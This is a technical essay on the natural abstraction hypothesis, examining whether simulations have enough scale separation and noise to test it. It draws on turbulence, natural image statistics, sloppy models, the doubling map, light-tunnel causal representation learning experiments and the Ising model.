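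The block chain has this property. Even if the walker switches blocks only once in a million steps on average, a long enough wait erases all information about the starting block, so the block is irrelevant in the infinite limit. Over ten steps, though, the block's redundancy error is 0.0002 bits. The conditions in Wentworth and Lorell handle this better than the Telephone Theorem does, because they allow for errors and apply to whichever two parts the theorist picks, but someone then has to choose the distance. The three critics ask whether levels of abstraction are clearly separable or blend into one another, and both are mathematically possible. In the block chain, the same summary works well over a range of time spans, from a few steps to a few dozen at d = 0.001, while the nested chain has no such range.

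### Turbulence

The complaint that simulations are too clean assumes that reality has structure at many scales with no clear gaps between them. Turbulent flow is the best example of this. Stirring creates large eddies, which break up into smaller and smaller ones until friction turns the motion into heat. According to Kolmogorov's 1941 theory, across the middle range of distances, the average squared difference in velocity between two points grows as the two-thirds power of the distance between them. Moving the points ten times further apart within this range multiplies the average by about 4.6, whatever the starting distance, so no distance in the range stands out.

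The measurements roughly agree, and they are not consistent with a gap between scales. Küchler, Bewley and Bodenschatz (2021), in *Observation of Universality in Decaying Turbulence*, used a wind tunnel filled with dense gas at up to 15 times atmospheric pressure. Once the turbulence was strong enough, the velocity statistics settled into one shape that no longer depended on the turbulence's strength. This held from the smallest eddies up to about a tenth the size of the largest. The shape was not quite a power law, since the exponent varied by up to 0.2 with distance. Küchler, Bodenschatz and Bewley (2020), in *Scaling in Decaying Turbulence at High Reynolds Numbers*, corrected for the way the turbulence dies down and estimated the underlying exponent at 0.693, close to Kolmogorov's 0.667.

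The scales also influence one another. In Kolmogorov's theory an eddy turns over in a time proportional to the two-thirds power of its size, so an eddy half as large takes 0.63 times as long. Suppose a disturbance takes about one turnover to spread from an eddy to the next size up, twice as large. The time it needs to reach the largest eddies is then at most

1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + … = 2.7

turnovers of those eddies, however small the eddy where it began. *Renormalization-group perspective on spontaneous stochasticity* (2026) draws the general conclusion that disturbances from arbitrarily small scales can affect the largest ones within a finite time. Information also travels downwards. *Information-Thermodynamic Bound on Information Flow in Turbulent Cascade* (2022) contains a proof that the large eddies pass information about their fluctuations to the small ones. In simplified models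 with a few variables per scale, *Scale locality of information flow in shell models of turbulence* (2024) adds, most of it passes between neighbouring scales.

Turbulence can still be summarised. In the same wind tunnel, Clavier, Bodenschatz and Falkinhoff (2026), in *On the repeatability of turbulence*, repeated one sequence of motorised grid movements up to 30,000 times and recorded the wind speed behind the grid. In the experiment they analysed most closely, the average over all the runs kept about 40% of the energy of the large, slow fluctuations. If nothing about the flow were repeatable, that average would have flattened out to a constant speed. At one moment, 97% of the runs in that experiment had a wind speed above the mean.

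The small eddies, by contrast, averaged out much as independent random fluctuations would. Averaging N runs of such fluctuations leaves 1/N of their energy, and the energy left in the small scales matched 1/N to within 5%, for N from a few runs to tens of thousands. So there is good experimental support for the engineering practice of simulating only the large eddies and treating the small ones as random.

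Two runs of the same grid programme can be treated as the two parts of a system. The programme roughly mediates between them, and they share the repeatable large-scale motion. Redundancy is poor, because the unrepeatable part of the motion held between 35% and 90% of the energy, depending on the settings. Repeatability faded gradually as the eddies got smaller, with no empty gap between the repeatable scales and the random ones, and some large scales repeated much better than their neighbours.

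How entangled the scales are also depends on whether the flow is constantly stirred. In simulations with constant stirring, a small error spreads to every scale within a few turnovers. In the tunnel, where the turbulence was dying away, Clavier and colleagues found that the unrepeatable share of the energy stayed the same further downstream, where the flow was up to three times as old. They attribute this to errors spreading to ever larger eddies while friction drains the small eddies that the errors have already reached.

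### Photographs

Natural images also lack a preferred scale. In the 1990s, Ruderman and Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey state park and measured how the contrast in the pictures divides between coarse and fine patterns. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) describes their result as a power law, with power at spatial frequency k falling roughly as 1/k². Later measurements agree. *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) reports an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 for a photograph of the Okavango Delta in Botswana, and *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) reports a slope of about −2 over a more than tenfold range of frequencies.

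An exponent of −2 means that each doubling of frequency contributes equally to an image's contrast. The band between 2k and 4k contains four times as many patterns as the band between k and 2k, because an image is two-dimensional, but each pattern has a quarter of the power. Natural images therefore spread their contrast evenly over scales on a logarithmic axis, much as the nested chain spreads its switching rates.

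Photographs still contain distinct objects, each with a definite size, even though the scales have no gap on average over many scenes. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) credits Ruderman's 1997 work with one explanation of the power law, which is that a scene is a collage of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. According to Batterman and Woodward, brightness changes slowly inside an object and sharply at its edge, and the power law arises because such objects and edges occur at all sizes. A leaf's colour is a good natural latent over patches of that leaf, whatever the sizes of the other things in the picture.

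The power spectrum is also poor at distinguishing images by their content. Fifteen patches of the Okavango photograph had varied content but nearly the same spectra. A builder could therefore match the spectrum of natural images with random cloud-like patterns that contain no objects, and the result would be a worse model of a forest than dSprites.

Batterman and Woodward think networks with enormous numbers of adjustable parameters generalise to new pictures because real pictures come from a very particular family, with smooth regions, sharp edges and few cases halfway between a cat and a dog. Classical learning theory has trouble explaining this success because it allows for any data at all, including data hostile to learning. Batterman and Woodward also caution that the statistical patterns networks exploit may be too intricate to correspond to any category that people recognise.

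### Effective theories and sloppy models

Much of physics relies on gaps between scales that are wider than any in a toy world. An effective theory describes what happens at one scale and represents everything at much smaller scales by a few measured constants. The 1996 lectures *Effective Field Theories* use the hydrogen atom as an example. Its electron is bound by an energy of 13.6 electronvolts, while the mass of the top quark, a heavy elementary particle, corresponds to about 173 billion electronvolts. The top quark slightly alters the strength of the electric force, but physicists measure that strength directly, so they can compute hydrogen's energy levels without knowing that top quarks exist. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) says that physics could not have progressed if everything had happened at one scale.

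In these cases simulations have too little scale separation. The atoms in a plastic bottle vibrate about 10¹³ times a second, so a bottle that keeps its shape for a year does so through about 3 × 10²⁰ vibrations. Nobody can simulate a bottle atom by atom for that long.

Problems in physics may have more cleanly separated scales than problems in other sciences. In his lectures *Effective Field Theories*, Kaplan (1995) suggests that physics and biology differ largely because physics problems tend to have widely separated energy scales, whereas a biological system typically has many unrelated scales of similar size. If that is right, a simulated cell with one fast scale and one slow one leaves out the feature that makes cells hard to understand.

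Research on "sloppy" models complicates this contrast, because it has found compact summaries even where there is no obvious gap between scales. A model is sloppy if its predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of its parameters and hardly at all on the rest. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, showed how this happens in a model of particles hopping along a line. Seven parameters set the chances that a particle stays put or jumps to one of the six nearest sites. After one step, the positions of the particles reveal all seven equally well. After several steps, they mostly reveal how fast the total number of particles is changing, followed by the overall drift and then the rate of spreading. Finer features of the jumps, such as their lopsidedness, become harder to detect. This is why one diffusion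 equation describes both ink in water and smoke in air. Machta and colleagues found a similar ordering when they viewed a standard model of magnets at coarser and coarser scales.

Sloppiness is about a model's parameters and natural latents are about a system's parts, but we can connect them by treating two batches of data as the parts. As with Carol's coin, the batches are independent once the parameters are known, so the full list of parameters is a mediator. Each batch determines only the influential combinations of parameters with any accuracy, so only those combinations are close to redundant.

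In the hopping model, the ordering comes from the ratio of the length of the observation to the length of one step. Machta and colleagues point out that many other sciences have no such ratio of scales, yet their models are sloppy too. *Simulating is not always understanding* (2026) describes sloppiness as nearly universal in systems biology. It argues that sloppiness helps prediction but makes mechanisms harder to work out, since very different reaction rates can produce the same behaviour.

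This is good evidence that compact summaries don't require a clean gap. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reports that the importance of successive parameter combinations typically falls in roughly equal steps on a logarithmic scale. If each combination needs ten times as much data as the one before, an observer with a hundred times more data can use about two more of them. The list stays short but has no clear cutoff. The summaries again form a nested chain, which favours the claim that good summaries are small over the claim that there is a fixed set of them.

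It is uncertain how widely the pattern holds. Quinn and colleagues prove that a wide class of models must have it if their predictions vary smoothly enough. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), a paper on electrical generators, argues that the geometric approach does not explain why its results hold or when they should fail. The pattern also depends on what people measure. According to Machta and colleagues, it appears when experiments record collective behaviour but should not appear when experiments are designed to measure one parameter at a time.

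### Physics as a patchwork

The theories on either side of a gap may not fit together neatly. Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, argues that physics is a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts and range of scales. The limits that are supposed to turn one theory into another are often singular, which means that the mathematical structure changes abruptly. For example, ray optics, which treats light as straight lines, predicts infinite brightness at the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool. Wave optics gives the correct finite fringes, but physicists need special approximations to extract them, and the fringes belong to neither extreme. Stakenborg concludes that a mind trained at one scale need not arrive at concepts that work at another. On this view, today's neural networks agree with one another because they all learn from pictures and text made by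 people, at human scale.

The block chain shows why a singular limit matters less than it seems to. The starting block stays readable forever if d is exactly zero, but the infinite limit erases it completely if d is any larger. Yet at ten steps, the redundancy error falls smoothly from 0.91 to 0.44 to 0.08 to 0.01 as d shrinks. Natural latents depend on how well someone can predict over some actual distance, and predictions usually change smoothly even where the formal structure jumps. For example, Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity describe space and time quite differently, but their predictions near the ground differ by less than one part in a hundred million.

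The patchwork also depends on scale separation. Lens designers can use ray optics without solving wave equations because light's wavelength is thousands of times smaller than a lens. A theory can work on its own only where such gaps exist, so one would expect natural latents in each patch. The argument does weaken the claims that one set of abstractions fits all scales and that agreement at human scale implies agreement everywhere. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies neither claim, since it assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the same observations.

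### When a clean gap is a fair model

Whether a clean gap invalidates a test depends on what the test is for. A test of convergence needs a world that has a natural latent, and a small d is one way to provide it. The same world can't test abstractability, because the builder determines the result by choosing d.

Whether two well-separated scales make a fair model also depends on the domain. They do for gases, solid objects and atoms, where the real gap is even wider. For a stirred fluid or a living cell, a two-scale world leaves out the main difficulty. Photographs are an intermediate case. A world with one object size is a poor model of a forest, but a world with many object sizes and sharp edges could be a good one, even though its average statistics would show no gap between scales.

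A builder can often check whether a real system separates scales cleanly by measuring how quickly its different features fade, and can then give the simulated features similar rates. If the real rates are evenly spread, one learner may keep three digits of the nested chain and another only two because they have different horizons or memory limits, so this difference is not evidence against convergence. Learners with the same horizon and the same memory keeping different digits would be evidence against it.

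## Whether simulations have too little noise

Fast details become irrelevant to a slow summary only if something erases them. In the block chain, the walker erased them by picking a random room at every step, and the builder had to write that randomness into the program. In the physical world, chaos and noise erase them, but many simulations contain little of either.

Small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system. Suppose a player lines up balls on a frictionless table, ten ball-widths apart, and shoots the first along the row with an aim off by a millionth of a degree. Each ball strikes the next slightly off centre, which multiplies the error in direction by about nine. After six collisions the error is half a degree, and after eight the last ball leaves at more than 50 degrees to the row. But collisions conserve total energy, so someone who knows it to within 1% at the start still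 knows it to within 1% at the end.

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth treats this as a major reason to expect compact summaries. Chaos amplifies any uncertainty about the starting state until the observer can predict only what the system conserves, as with gas in a closed box. But a quantity doesn't have to be strictly conserved to serve as a summary. If a biologist counts a colony of about 1,000 cells to within 1%, and the colony doubles every hour, she can predict its size ten hours later, about a million cells, to within 1%, because the error and the colony both grow about a thousandfold.

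Noise can also erase information as it passes from one part of a system to another. Engineers describe a resistor by a single number, its resistance, and ignore the positions of its molecules. According to Wentworth, this works because random motion in everything between two distant components erases the molecular details of each before they can affect the other, as mediation requires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) explains that chaotic systems are deterministic, so each exact state has only one possible future, and that they appear random because we describe their states coarsely. Whether a detail is lost therefore depends on how precisely the observer can see the state. Nobody can see the exact state of a real gas, but a learner in a simulation may receive the simulation's exact state.

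Too little noise can bias a simulated test in two opposite directions. It makes a planted factor easier to recover. In World A with one copy of the coin toss in each part, lowering each cell's chance of flipping from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the uncertainty about the toss that remains after seeing one part from 0.47 bits to 0.08, and removing the noise cuts it to zero. A factor that real conditions would blur then becomes a perfect natural latent without the repetition that World A otherwise needs. But a noiseless world also keeps details that real noise would erase, so a learner has many other things worth remembering and need not settle on the summary.

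### The doubling map

A very simple chaotic system shows the second bias. The doubling map takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part:

x → 2x mod 1

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the digit that crosses the point. So 0.1011 becomes 0.011, then 0.11, then 0.1. An observer who measures x to b binary digits knows b − 1 digits of the next value and none after b steps. Measuring x a thousand times more precisely adds about ten digits, which extends the forecast by only ten steps.

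After b steps, the exact state consists of the digits that the observer could not read at the start. A program that stores these digits still has a detailed record of the starting value, though an incomplete one because the map discards one digit at every step. The baker's map, a two-dimensional relative, moves that digit into a second coordinate instead, so its exact state contains the whole past.

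We can see what this does to a natural latent by adding a label to the system, a single bit that never changes. The two parts are the system's state at the start and its state some steps later. Either state determines the label exactly, so redundancy is perfect. The mediation error is the number of digits of the later x that an observer who knows the label could still predict from the earlier x.

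| Binary digits of x that the observer reads | Mediation error after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 20 | 15 bits | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| All 53 that the program stores | 48 bits | 43 bits | 13 bits |

The label is an exact natural latent over ten steps for an observer who reads ten digits, but a very poor one for a learner that receives the program's full state, because 43 bits of fine detail also carry over. A learner with a large memory could reasonably store that detail, and an experimenter who expected it to store only the label would wrongly count this against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

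Noise removes the disagreement. If noise randomly replaces every digit after the 20th before each step, then after 20 steps nothing of the starting value is left, and the label is an exact natural latent even for an observer who reads every digit. Without the noise, the label is a good summary only for observers who can read a limited number of digits.

The stored digits also run out. Each doubling shifts the digits one place to the left, and the computer fills the last place with a zero. A start value stored as 53 binary digits after the point therefore reaches exactly 0 within 53 steps. Li (2018), in *When Chaos Meets Computers*, worked this out for the standard 64-bit number format, which can store small numbers with more places after the point. An average start value takes about 53 steps to reach 0, and the smallest take more than 1,000. This happens even though the computer does every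 doubling without rounding error. The true map wanders over the whole interval forever from almost every starting point.

The result depends on the machine's arithmetic. According to Wolfram Science, a typical pocket calculator works in base 10 and gives different results from a computer. A calculator that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and back to 0.2, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. An ordinary computer cannot store 0.2 exactly in binary, and from its nearest approximation it reaches 0 on the 54th step. An experimenter looking for long-lasting information would find a cycle on the calculator and a fixed point on the computer, and neither is typical of the map.

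Li warns that the result does not carry over directly to most other chaotic systems. In many of those, the computer rounds at each step, which acts as a small disturbance. The computed path leaves the true one after about as many steps as the machine has bits, although it may stay close to some other true path.

The simulation of the doubling map is easy to repair. If the program puts a random digit instead of a zero in the last place at each step, the simulated values behave like those of the true map from a random starting point. This noise makes the simulation more accurate, and the builder can work out from the mathematics exactly what noise to add.

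### The light tunnel

Physical apparatus rarely produces such clean data, and an experiment with real light shows how much a learner's success can depend on it. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three methods for causal representation learning, which aims to recover the factors that produced raw observations, such as pictures. Some methods also try to recover which factors cause which.

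The apparatus is a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a lamp at one end and a camera at the other. Between them are two polarizers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction. A computer controls five inputs: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angles of the two polarizers, which motors rotate. The outputs are the camera's pictures and sensor readings of the light at three points in the tunnel, the current the lamp draws, and the polarizer angles.

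By Malus's law, the light that passes both polarizers is proportional to the squared cosine of the angle between them, so turning one 30 degrees out of alignment cuts the light to about 75% of its maximum. At 90 degrees, a real pair still lets a little light through. Each polarizer's own angle also affects the picture, because reflections from the frames make a faint ring around the edge that shows where each one points. A small network trained on labeled pictures explained 97.6% of the variation in the five inputs on new pictures, so the pictures contain the information needed to estimate the inputs.

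The noise comes from the lamp and the sensors. The lamp sets its brightness by switching on and off 2,000 times a second, and this flicker interacts in a complicated way with the camera and the light sensors. The sensors also add errors of their own. Turning the polarizers changes the balance between the two sources, since dimming the light also dims its flicker.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the tunnel with a deterministic simulator, which returns the same output every time for the same inputs. Its sensor readings come from physical formulas, and its pictures come from a small neural network trained on 108,900 real ones.

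One of the three was a contrastive method that Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, which needs pictures from several conditions. The researchers used six conditions, with 10,000 pictures in each. In the first, the five inputs varied according to a rule the researchers had written, with causal arrows between them. In each of the others, the researchers shifted the average of one input. The method learns to tell the shifted pictures from the ordinary ones, and in theory this is enough to recover the inputs and the arrows.

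The main score pairs each learned number with a different true input, using the pairing that fits best, and averages the strengths of the five correlations. A perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on simulated pictures, averaged over five random starting points, and 0.285 on real ones. It made two errors in the arrows on simulated pictures and an average of 7.6 on real ones, counting a reversed arrow as two errors. The arrows it drew from the real pictures also varied greatly between starting points. A search over 54 combinations of settings did not raise the average recovery score above 0.36.

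Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is highly sensitive to noise in the process that turns inputs into pictures. They suggest that it depends on detecting a shift in the numbers it has learned, a delicate statistical task that noise makes harder. This is the most likely explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate noise, because the simulated pictures also lose some of the fine detail in the ring around the edge. Tests on simulated pictures with gradually increasing noise would have separated the two effects.

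### Failures without noise

The other two methods also failed on the simulated data. CITRIS learns from a sequence in time, in which each input depends on earlier values, along with a record of which input, if any, the experimenters have just reset. Its score is the share of the variation in each true input that each part of the learned code explains, which should be near 1 for the matching part and near 0 for the others.

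| Method and measure | Ideal | Simulated data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: average correlation with the true inputs | 1 | 0.891 | 0.285 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal arrows | 0 | 2.0 | 7.6 |
| CITRIS: average score for the matching input | 1 | 0.120 | 0.092 |
| CITRIS: highest score for a wrong input | 0 | 0.636 | 0.620 |

CITRIS had done well on synthetic pictures that look much more complicated than these, and the researchers don't know why it failed here. One difference is that its developers had chosen their best models with a measure that requires the true factors. Gamella and colleagues didn't use that measure because nobody would have the true factors in a real application.

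The third method learns from several "views" of the same event and keeps only what they share. The views were the pictures, the lamp current together with the first two light sensors, and one reading for each polarizer's angle. The method recovered the lamp colours fairly well from the pictures and the light readings. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from the pictures and the angle readings, although an angle reading is almost a copy of the true angle. Its scores were about the same on simulated and real data.

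This failure is the most relevant of the three to natural abstractions. A polarizer's angle is close to a natural latent over the picture and the angle reading. A network trained with the correct answers recovered the angle almost perfectly from either one, so redundancy nearly holds. Once the angle is known, only electrical noise remains in the reading, so mediation nearly holds too. The part of the method that processes pictures was also capable of the task, because the same network explained 99.3% of the variation in the angles when trained with the correct answers.

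The method nevertheless learned the colours, which affect every pixel and arrive in separate red, green and blue channels, but missed the angles, which leave their separate traces in a faint ring. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not rule this out, since training can miss a variable that comes close to meeting both conditions.

Real noise doesn't always make a method fail, either. In an earlier test on the same tunnel, a standard linear method recovered the three lamp settings from real, noisy light-sensor readings. The sensors respond almost linearly to the lamp, as the method assumes. The same method failed on the tunnel's pictures, where the relationship is not linear and there are thousands of pixels.

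Gamella and colleagues set two limits on their results. They wrote the causal structure among the five inputs themselves, so the test covers only the step from inputs to observations. As with the easy toy worlds, only failing the test is informative.

A third limit is that the five inputs are designated factors. Physics produced the pictures, so the builder could not shape that step to suit a method, but the researchers chose which controls to install. If the two parts are the light sensor behind the polarizers and a second sensor beside it, both would respond to the angle between the polarizers, and neither would reveal the separate angles. The natural latent over those parts would involve the difference between the angles, which is not in the answer key.

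### Whether adding noise repairs a simulation

The obvious remedy is to add random noise to the simulated data, usually a bell-curve error of fixed size on every reading. A test on the tunnel suggests that this can leave the data too easy. Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), who introduced the apparatus in *The Causal Chambers*, gave real sensor readings to a method that searches for the formula behind a set of data. Five runs from different random starting points produced different formulas that fitted the data about equally well. When the researchers instead simulated the readings from Malus's law and added bell-curve noise, the method found the correct formula in every run.

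The method would therefore have scored perfectly on a benchmark that used the noisy simulation. The simulation's errors may not be limited to noise, since real sensors and polarizers also depart from the simple law in ways that aren't random.

Unlike the usual kind of noise, the tunnel's noise changes in size with the inputs. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the lamp's flicker is 2% of the light that arrives and the sensor adds an error of 5 units. With the polarizers aligned and 1,000 units arriving, the flicker is 20 units and the total noise is about 21. With the polarizers crossed and 10 units arriving, the flicker is 0.2 units and the total noise is about 5. A simulation with a fixed error of 5 units would be right for crossed polarizers but have far too little noise for aligned ones.

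Noise of this kind hides the factors, but it can also carry information about them. Its size changes with the angle, so a learner that sees several readings at the same settings could estimate the angle from their scatter alone. Unrealistic noise could therefore add or remove clues compared with reality. The causal benchmarks had the same problem with variances.

Trained networks react to the amount of noise in their data. The same researchers built a wind tunnel, a chamber with two fans and several pressure sensors, and trained a network to infer a hatch's position from a pressure curve. The network could fail when they changed only how many readings the sensor averages. Averaging more readings makes the measurements less noisy, and data with less noise than the training data can be as unfamiliar to a network as data with more.

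Cleaner data can also hide the difference between a good method and a crude one. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) describes tests on a newer light tunnel in which a hidden factor influences both a cause and its effect, and the learner is given only a noisy stand-in for that factor. When the noise was low, treating the stand-in as the hidden factor gave about the same estimates as a new method designed to correct for the noise, because there was little noise to correct.

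Simulated noise from a well-designed generator is as good as random for any realistic learner. Computers usually make random numbers by a fixed rule from a short starting value called a seed, so a learner that worked out the seed could predict all the noise. But this would take an impractical amount of computation, and ordinary training is very unlikely to find the seed by chance.

The difficulty is knowing what noise to add. For the doubling map, the builder can derive it mathematically. For a camera in a light tunnel, someone has to measure it, for example by recording how pictures taken at the same settings vary. If the builder just picks an amount, the result depends on that choice. In World A with five copies in each part, raising each cell's chance of flipping from 0.1 to 0.3 would raise the uncertainty left by one part from 0.043 bits to about 0.6.

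### Later work with the tunnels

Researchers have since used the tunnels to check methods developed on synthetic data, with mixed results. According to *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026), pretrained forecasting models failed on the real tunnels in a way that synthetic tests could not reveal. When an experimenter changed a fan's setting in the wind tunnel, the models' pressure forecasts moved by only 0.2 to 0.5 times the true effect. In the light tunnel, forecasts moved by 0.6 to 0.8 times the true effect. Further training raised the response in the wind tunnel to about 0.7 times the true effect, but the response in the light tunnel overshot to between 1.6 and 2.1 times.

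On the other side, *CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained entirely on synthetic data did well at recovering causal arrows from the light tunnel's real measurements. Synthetic training can therefore transfer to a physical system. The task is easier than that of Gamella, Bing and Runge in one important respect, because the learner is given the relevant variables and only has to find the connections between them. Some methods still find this hard. In *CausalArena* (2026), an established search method called GIES found 72% of the light tunnel's true arrows, but only 42% of the arrows it drew were correct.

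*CIDER-FM* (2026) used the tunnel's deterministic simulator to choose which experimental data to give its model, and fixed that choice before testing the model on real measurements. A flaw in the simulator could therefore lead to a poor choice of data, but could not inflate the final score. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (Goddard and Xiang, 2026) also used both simulated and real tunnel data for testing, and its classifier beat the alternatives tested when conditions changed between training and testing.

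None of these studies attempted the original task of recovering the five inputs from the pictures without being told the answers. No method appears to have succeeded at this on the real pictures yet.

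## Physical systems whose code names no high-level factor

The light tunnel's pictures came from real physics, but the answer key was still a list of controls that people had installed. Another way to answer the circularity argument is to use a simulation with no answer key. The builder writes only low-level rules, in which no variable stands for the abstraction, and then checks what summary the running system supports. A particle simulation works like this, but chaos makes it hard to analyse. The Ising model is a better starting point because physicists can calculate much of its behaviour exactly.

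### One rule at three temperatures

The Ising model is a simplified magnet. Every point of a very large square grid has a spin, which is either +1 (up) or −1 (down). Two neighbouring spins add −1 to the total energy E if they match and +1 if they don't, and spins further apart do not interact. Each arrangement of the whole grid then occurs with a probability proportional to

e^(−E/T)

where T is the temperature, in units of the coupling between neighbours. The rule treats up and down alike, so the grid as a whole is equally likely to favour either. It does not mention magnetisation, which is the average of all the spins.

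When all four neighbours of a spin are up, the energy is 8 higher if the spin points down than if it points up, so the odds of down against up are e^(−8/T) to 1. The spin is up 98% of the time at temperature 2.0 and 93.5% of the time at 3.0. With three neighbours up and one down, the figures are 88% and 79%. Given its neighbours, a single spin therefore behaves much the same at both temperatures.

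Over long distances they are completely different. Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model in the 1940s, and below a critical temperature of about 2.27 the magnetisation has the size

m = [1 − 1/sinh⁴(2/T)]^(1/8)

At T = 2.0, sinh(1) is 1.175 and its fourth power is 1.907, so m is (1 − 0.524)^(1/8), or 0.91. About 96 spins in 100 therefore point the same way, even in regions too far apart to affect each other directly. Above the critical temperature the magnetisation is zero.

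At a temperature of 2.0, the overall sign (mostly up or mostly down) is a natural latent between distant blocks of the grid. A single spin leaves only 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the sign, and a block leaves far less. A majority vote over a block 40 spins wide gives the wrong sign only if a patch of reversed spins fills about half the block. Such a patch has a boundary about 100 spins long, and each extra unit of boundary makes it about a fifth less likely, so the vote is wrong far less than once in a million times. Redundancy therefore holds almost perfectly. Mediation holds too, because once the sign is known, the remaining correlations shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every 2.2 sites.

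At temperature 3.0, correlations also die out over about 2.1 sites, but the spins have no overall sign. Distant blocks therefore share almost no information, which leaves nothing to summarise. The table gives the information that one spin carries about another in the same row.

| Temperature | Spins 20 sites apart | 200 sites apart | 2,000 sites apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
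| 2.27 (critical) | 0.08 bits | 0.025 bits | 0.008 bits |
| 3.0 | under 0.00000001 bits | effectively 0 | effectively 0 |

At the critical temperature, the correlation between two spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4. Moving them ten times further apart multiplies the correlation by 0.56, whatever the starting distance, so no length scale is special. The grid has regions of up and down spins of every size. Two blocks 10 spins wide and 30 apart share about as much information as two blocks 1,000 wide and 3,000 apart.

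Two distant blocks of the critical grid have no good natural latent, because no variable can be read reliably from each of them. A compact summary of one block's information about the other still exists, although such a summary usually accompanies a natural latent. The part of the correlation that comes from the blocks' average spins falls as the distance to the power −1/4, while the next most persistent part, from their energies, falls as the distance to the power −2. At ten block-widths, the first has fallen to roughly a half and the second to roughly a hundredth. A block's average spin is therefore most of what matters far away, even though the other block determines it only loosely.

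The same program thus produces a natural latent, none, or something in between, depending on one number that does not label any of these outcomes. This improves on World A, where the builder copied the summary into every cell.

### Predicting one region from another

To be a useful abstraction, the sign must help an observer who can do only a little computation. *Conditional On Long-Range Signal, Ising Still Factors Locally* gives a rough proof that it does at low temperature. Once the observer knows the sign, a rule that links only neighbours can still describe the grid, so the observer can predict one small region without modelling the rest.

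The proof uses S, the sum of all the spins. On a grid of a million spins at T = 2.0, S is close to either +911,000 or −911,000, and it varies by only about 900 around each value. Multiplying the probability of every arrangement by e^(λS), with λ = 0.00003, makes the "down" arrangements practically vanish, because the factor is about e^55, or more than 10²³, times larger for the "up" arrangements. Within either group the factor varies by only about 3%, so the relative probabilities stay nearly the same. The factor is also a product of separate factors for each spin, equivalent to a very weak magnetic field over the whole grid, so it adds no long-range links to the rule.

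An observer in one region can therefore estimate the sign from nearby spins, remember only that, and later use it to predict spins somewhere else. This works only if the two groups of spins are much further apart than they are wide, which is a form of scale separation. At the critical temperature the groups overlap and this method fails. The post leaves open what structure would replace it.

### Training networks on the grid

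A reader of Wentworth's work proposed training neural networks on systems like this one. The network would receive the spins of an Ising grid, or the pixels of a cat picture, and learn to output variables that make the inputs as nearly independent as possible. A penalty would limit how much information those variables could hold. The experimenter would compare the variables with those found by other networks and those used by physicists. A second network could learn to rebuild the inputs from the variables, and the experimenter could test the pair against ordinary networks on other tasks. The reader expected ordinary networks to learn the same variables only if they had several tasks to solve, since one task might not require all of them.

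The proposal needs a change before it would find the magnetisation. If every spin counts as a separate part, the sign of the magnetisation does not make the parts independent. At T = 2.0, neighbours match 93.6% of the time, but they would match only 91.5% of the time if they were independent given the sign. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each white spin interacts only with black ones, so a network could make the white spins independent by recording every black spin. The penalty rules out this large solution, but the result then depends on how large the experimenter makes the penalty. Using well-separated blocks as the parts avoids the problem, so the choice of partition matters here too.

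Physicists have run an experiment close to the modified proposal. *Certifying Learned Variables* (Freeborn, 2026) describes how Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2018) trained a network to compress a small block of Ising spins into one variable that kept as much information as possible about a distant region. A buffer separated the block from that region, so the network could not succeed by recording short-range details. It received sample grids but no energy rule or suggested summary. It learned majority rule, which gives the variable the value of most spins in the block.

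The physicists then applied the learned rule repeatedly to its own output, replacing blocks of spins with single spins each time. From how the system changed, they estimated how fast the correlation length, the distance over which spins stay correlated, grows near the critical temperature T_c. According to theory, it grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), where ν is exactly 1. They estimated ν to be 1.0 ± 0.15.

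A related experiment had a less obvious answer than majority rule. In a dimer model, each tile covers two neighbouring points on a grid. Physicists describe the model's large-scale behaviour with a smoothly varying height, which appears nowhere in the tiles. According to Freeborn, the same general approach recovered this height field and estimated one of its characteristic exponents as 1.00037; the theoretical value is 1.

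These are probably the best results so far for the idea behind Wentworth's convergence experiment, though the physicists had other aims. They show that a system can contain a summary its code does not name, and that a network can learn it. But the network was trained to keep information about distant regions, which is nearly Wentworth's definition of an abstraction. Finding the same variable in a network trained for an unrelated purpose would be better evidence that different minds converge.

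### Billiard balls and a random network

Wentworth often explains information at a distance with billiard balls, including in the slides for a Topos Institute talk, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. The same slides list singular values that fall very quickly: 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001. Singular values measure how strongly each independent pattern in one region varies together with a pattern in another. These match the results in *Computing Natural Abstractions* for Wentworth's random network of 50,000 linearly linked variables, and did not come from billiard balls. The linear method used there later failed on chaotic systems.

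In the linear experiment, Wentworth compared one region of the network with two others far away. The two strongest patterns in the first region were nearly the same in both comparisons, with correlations of about 0.996. As the region grew, the number of variables on its boundary increased but the size of the summary did not. One weakness is that singular values depend on units. A quantity that barely varies can pass perfectly from one region to another and still have a tiny covariance, so the cutoff between real patterns and numerical error depends partly on scale.

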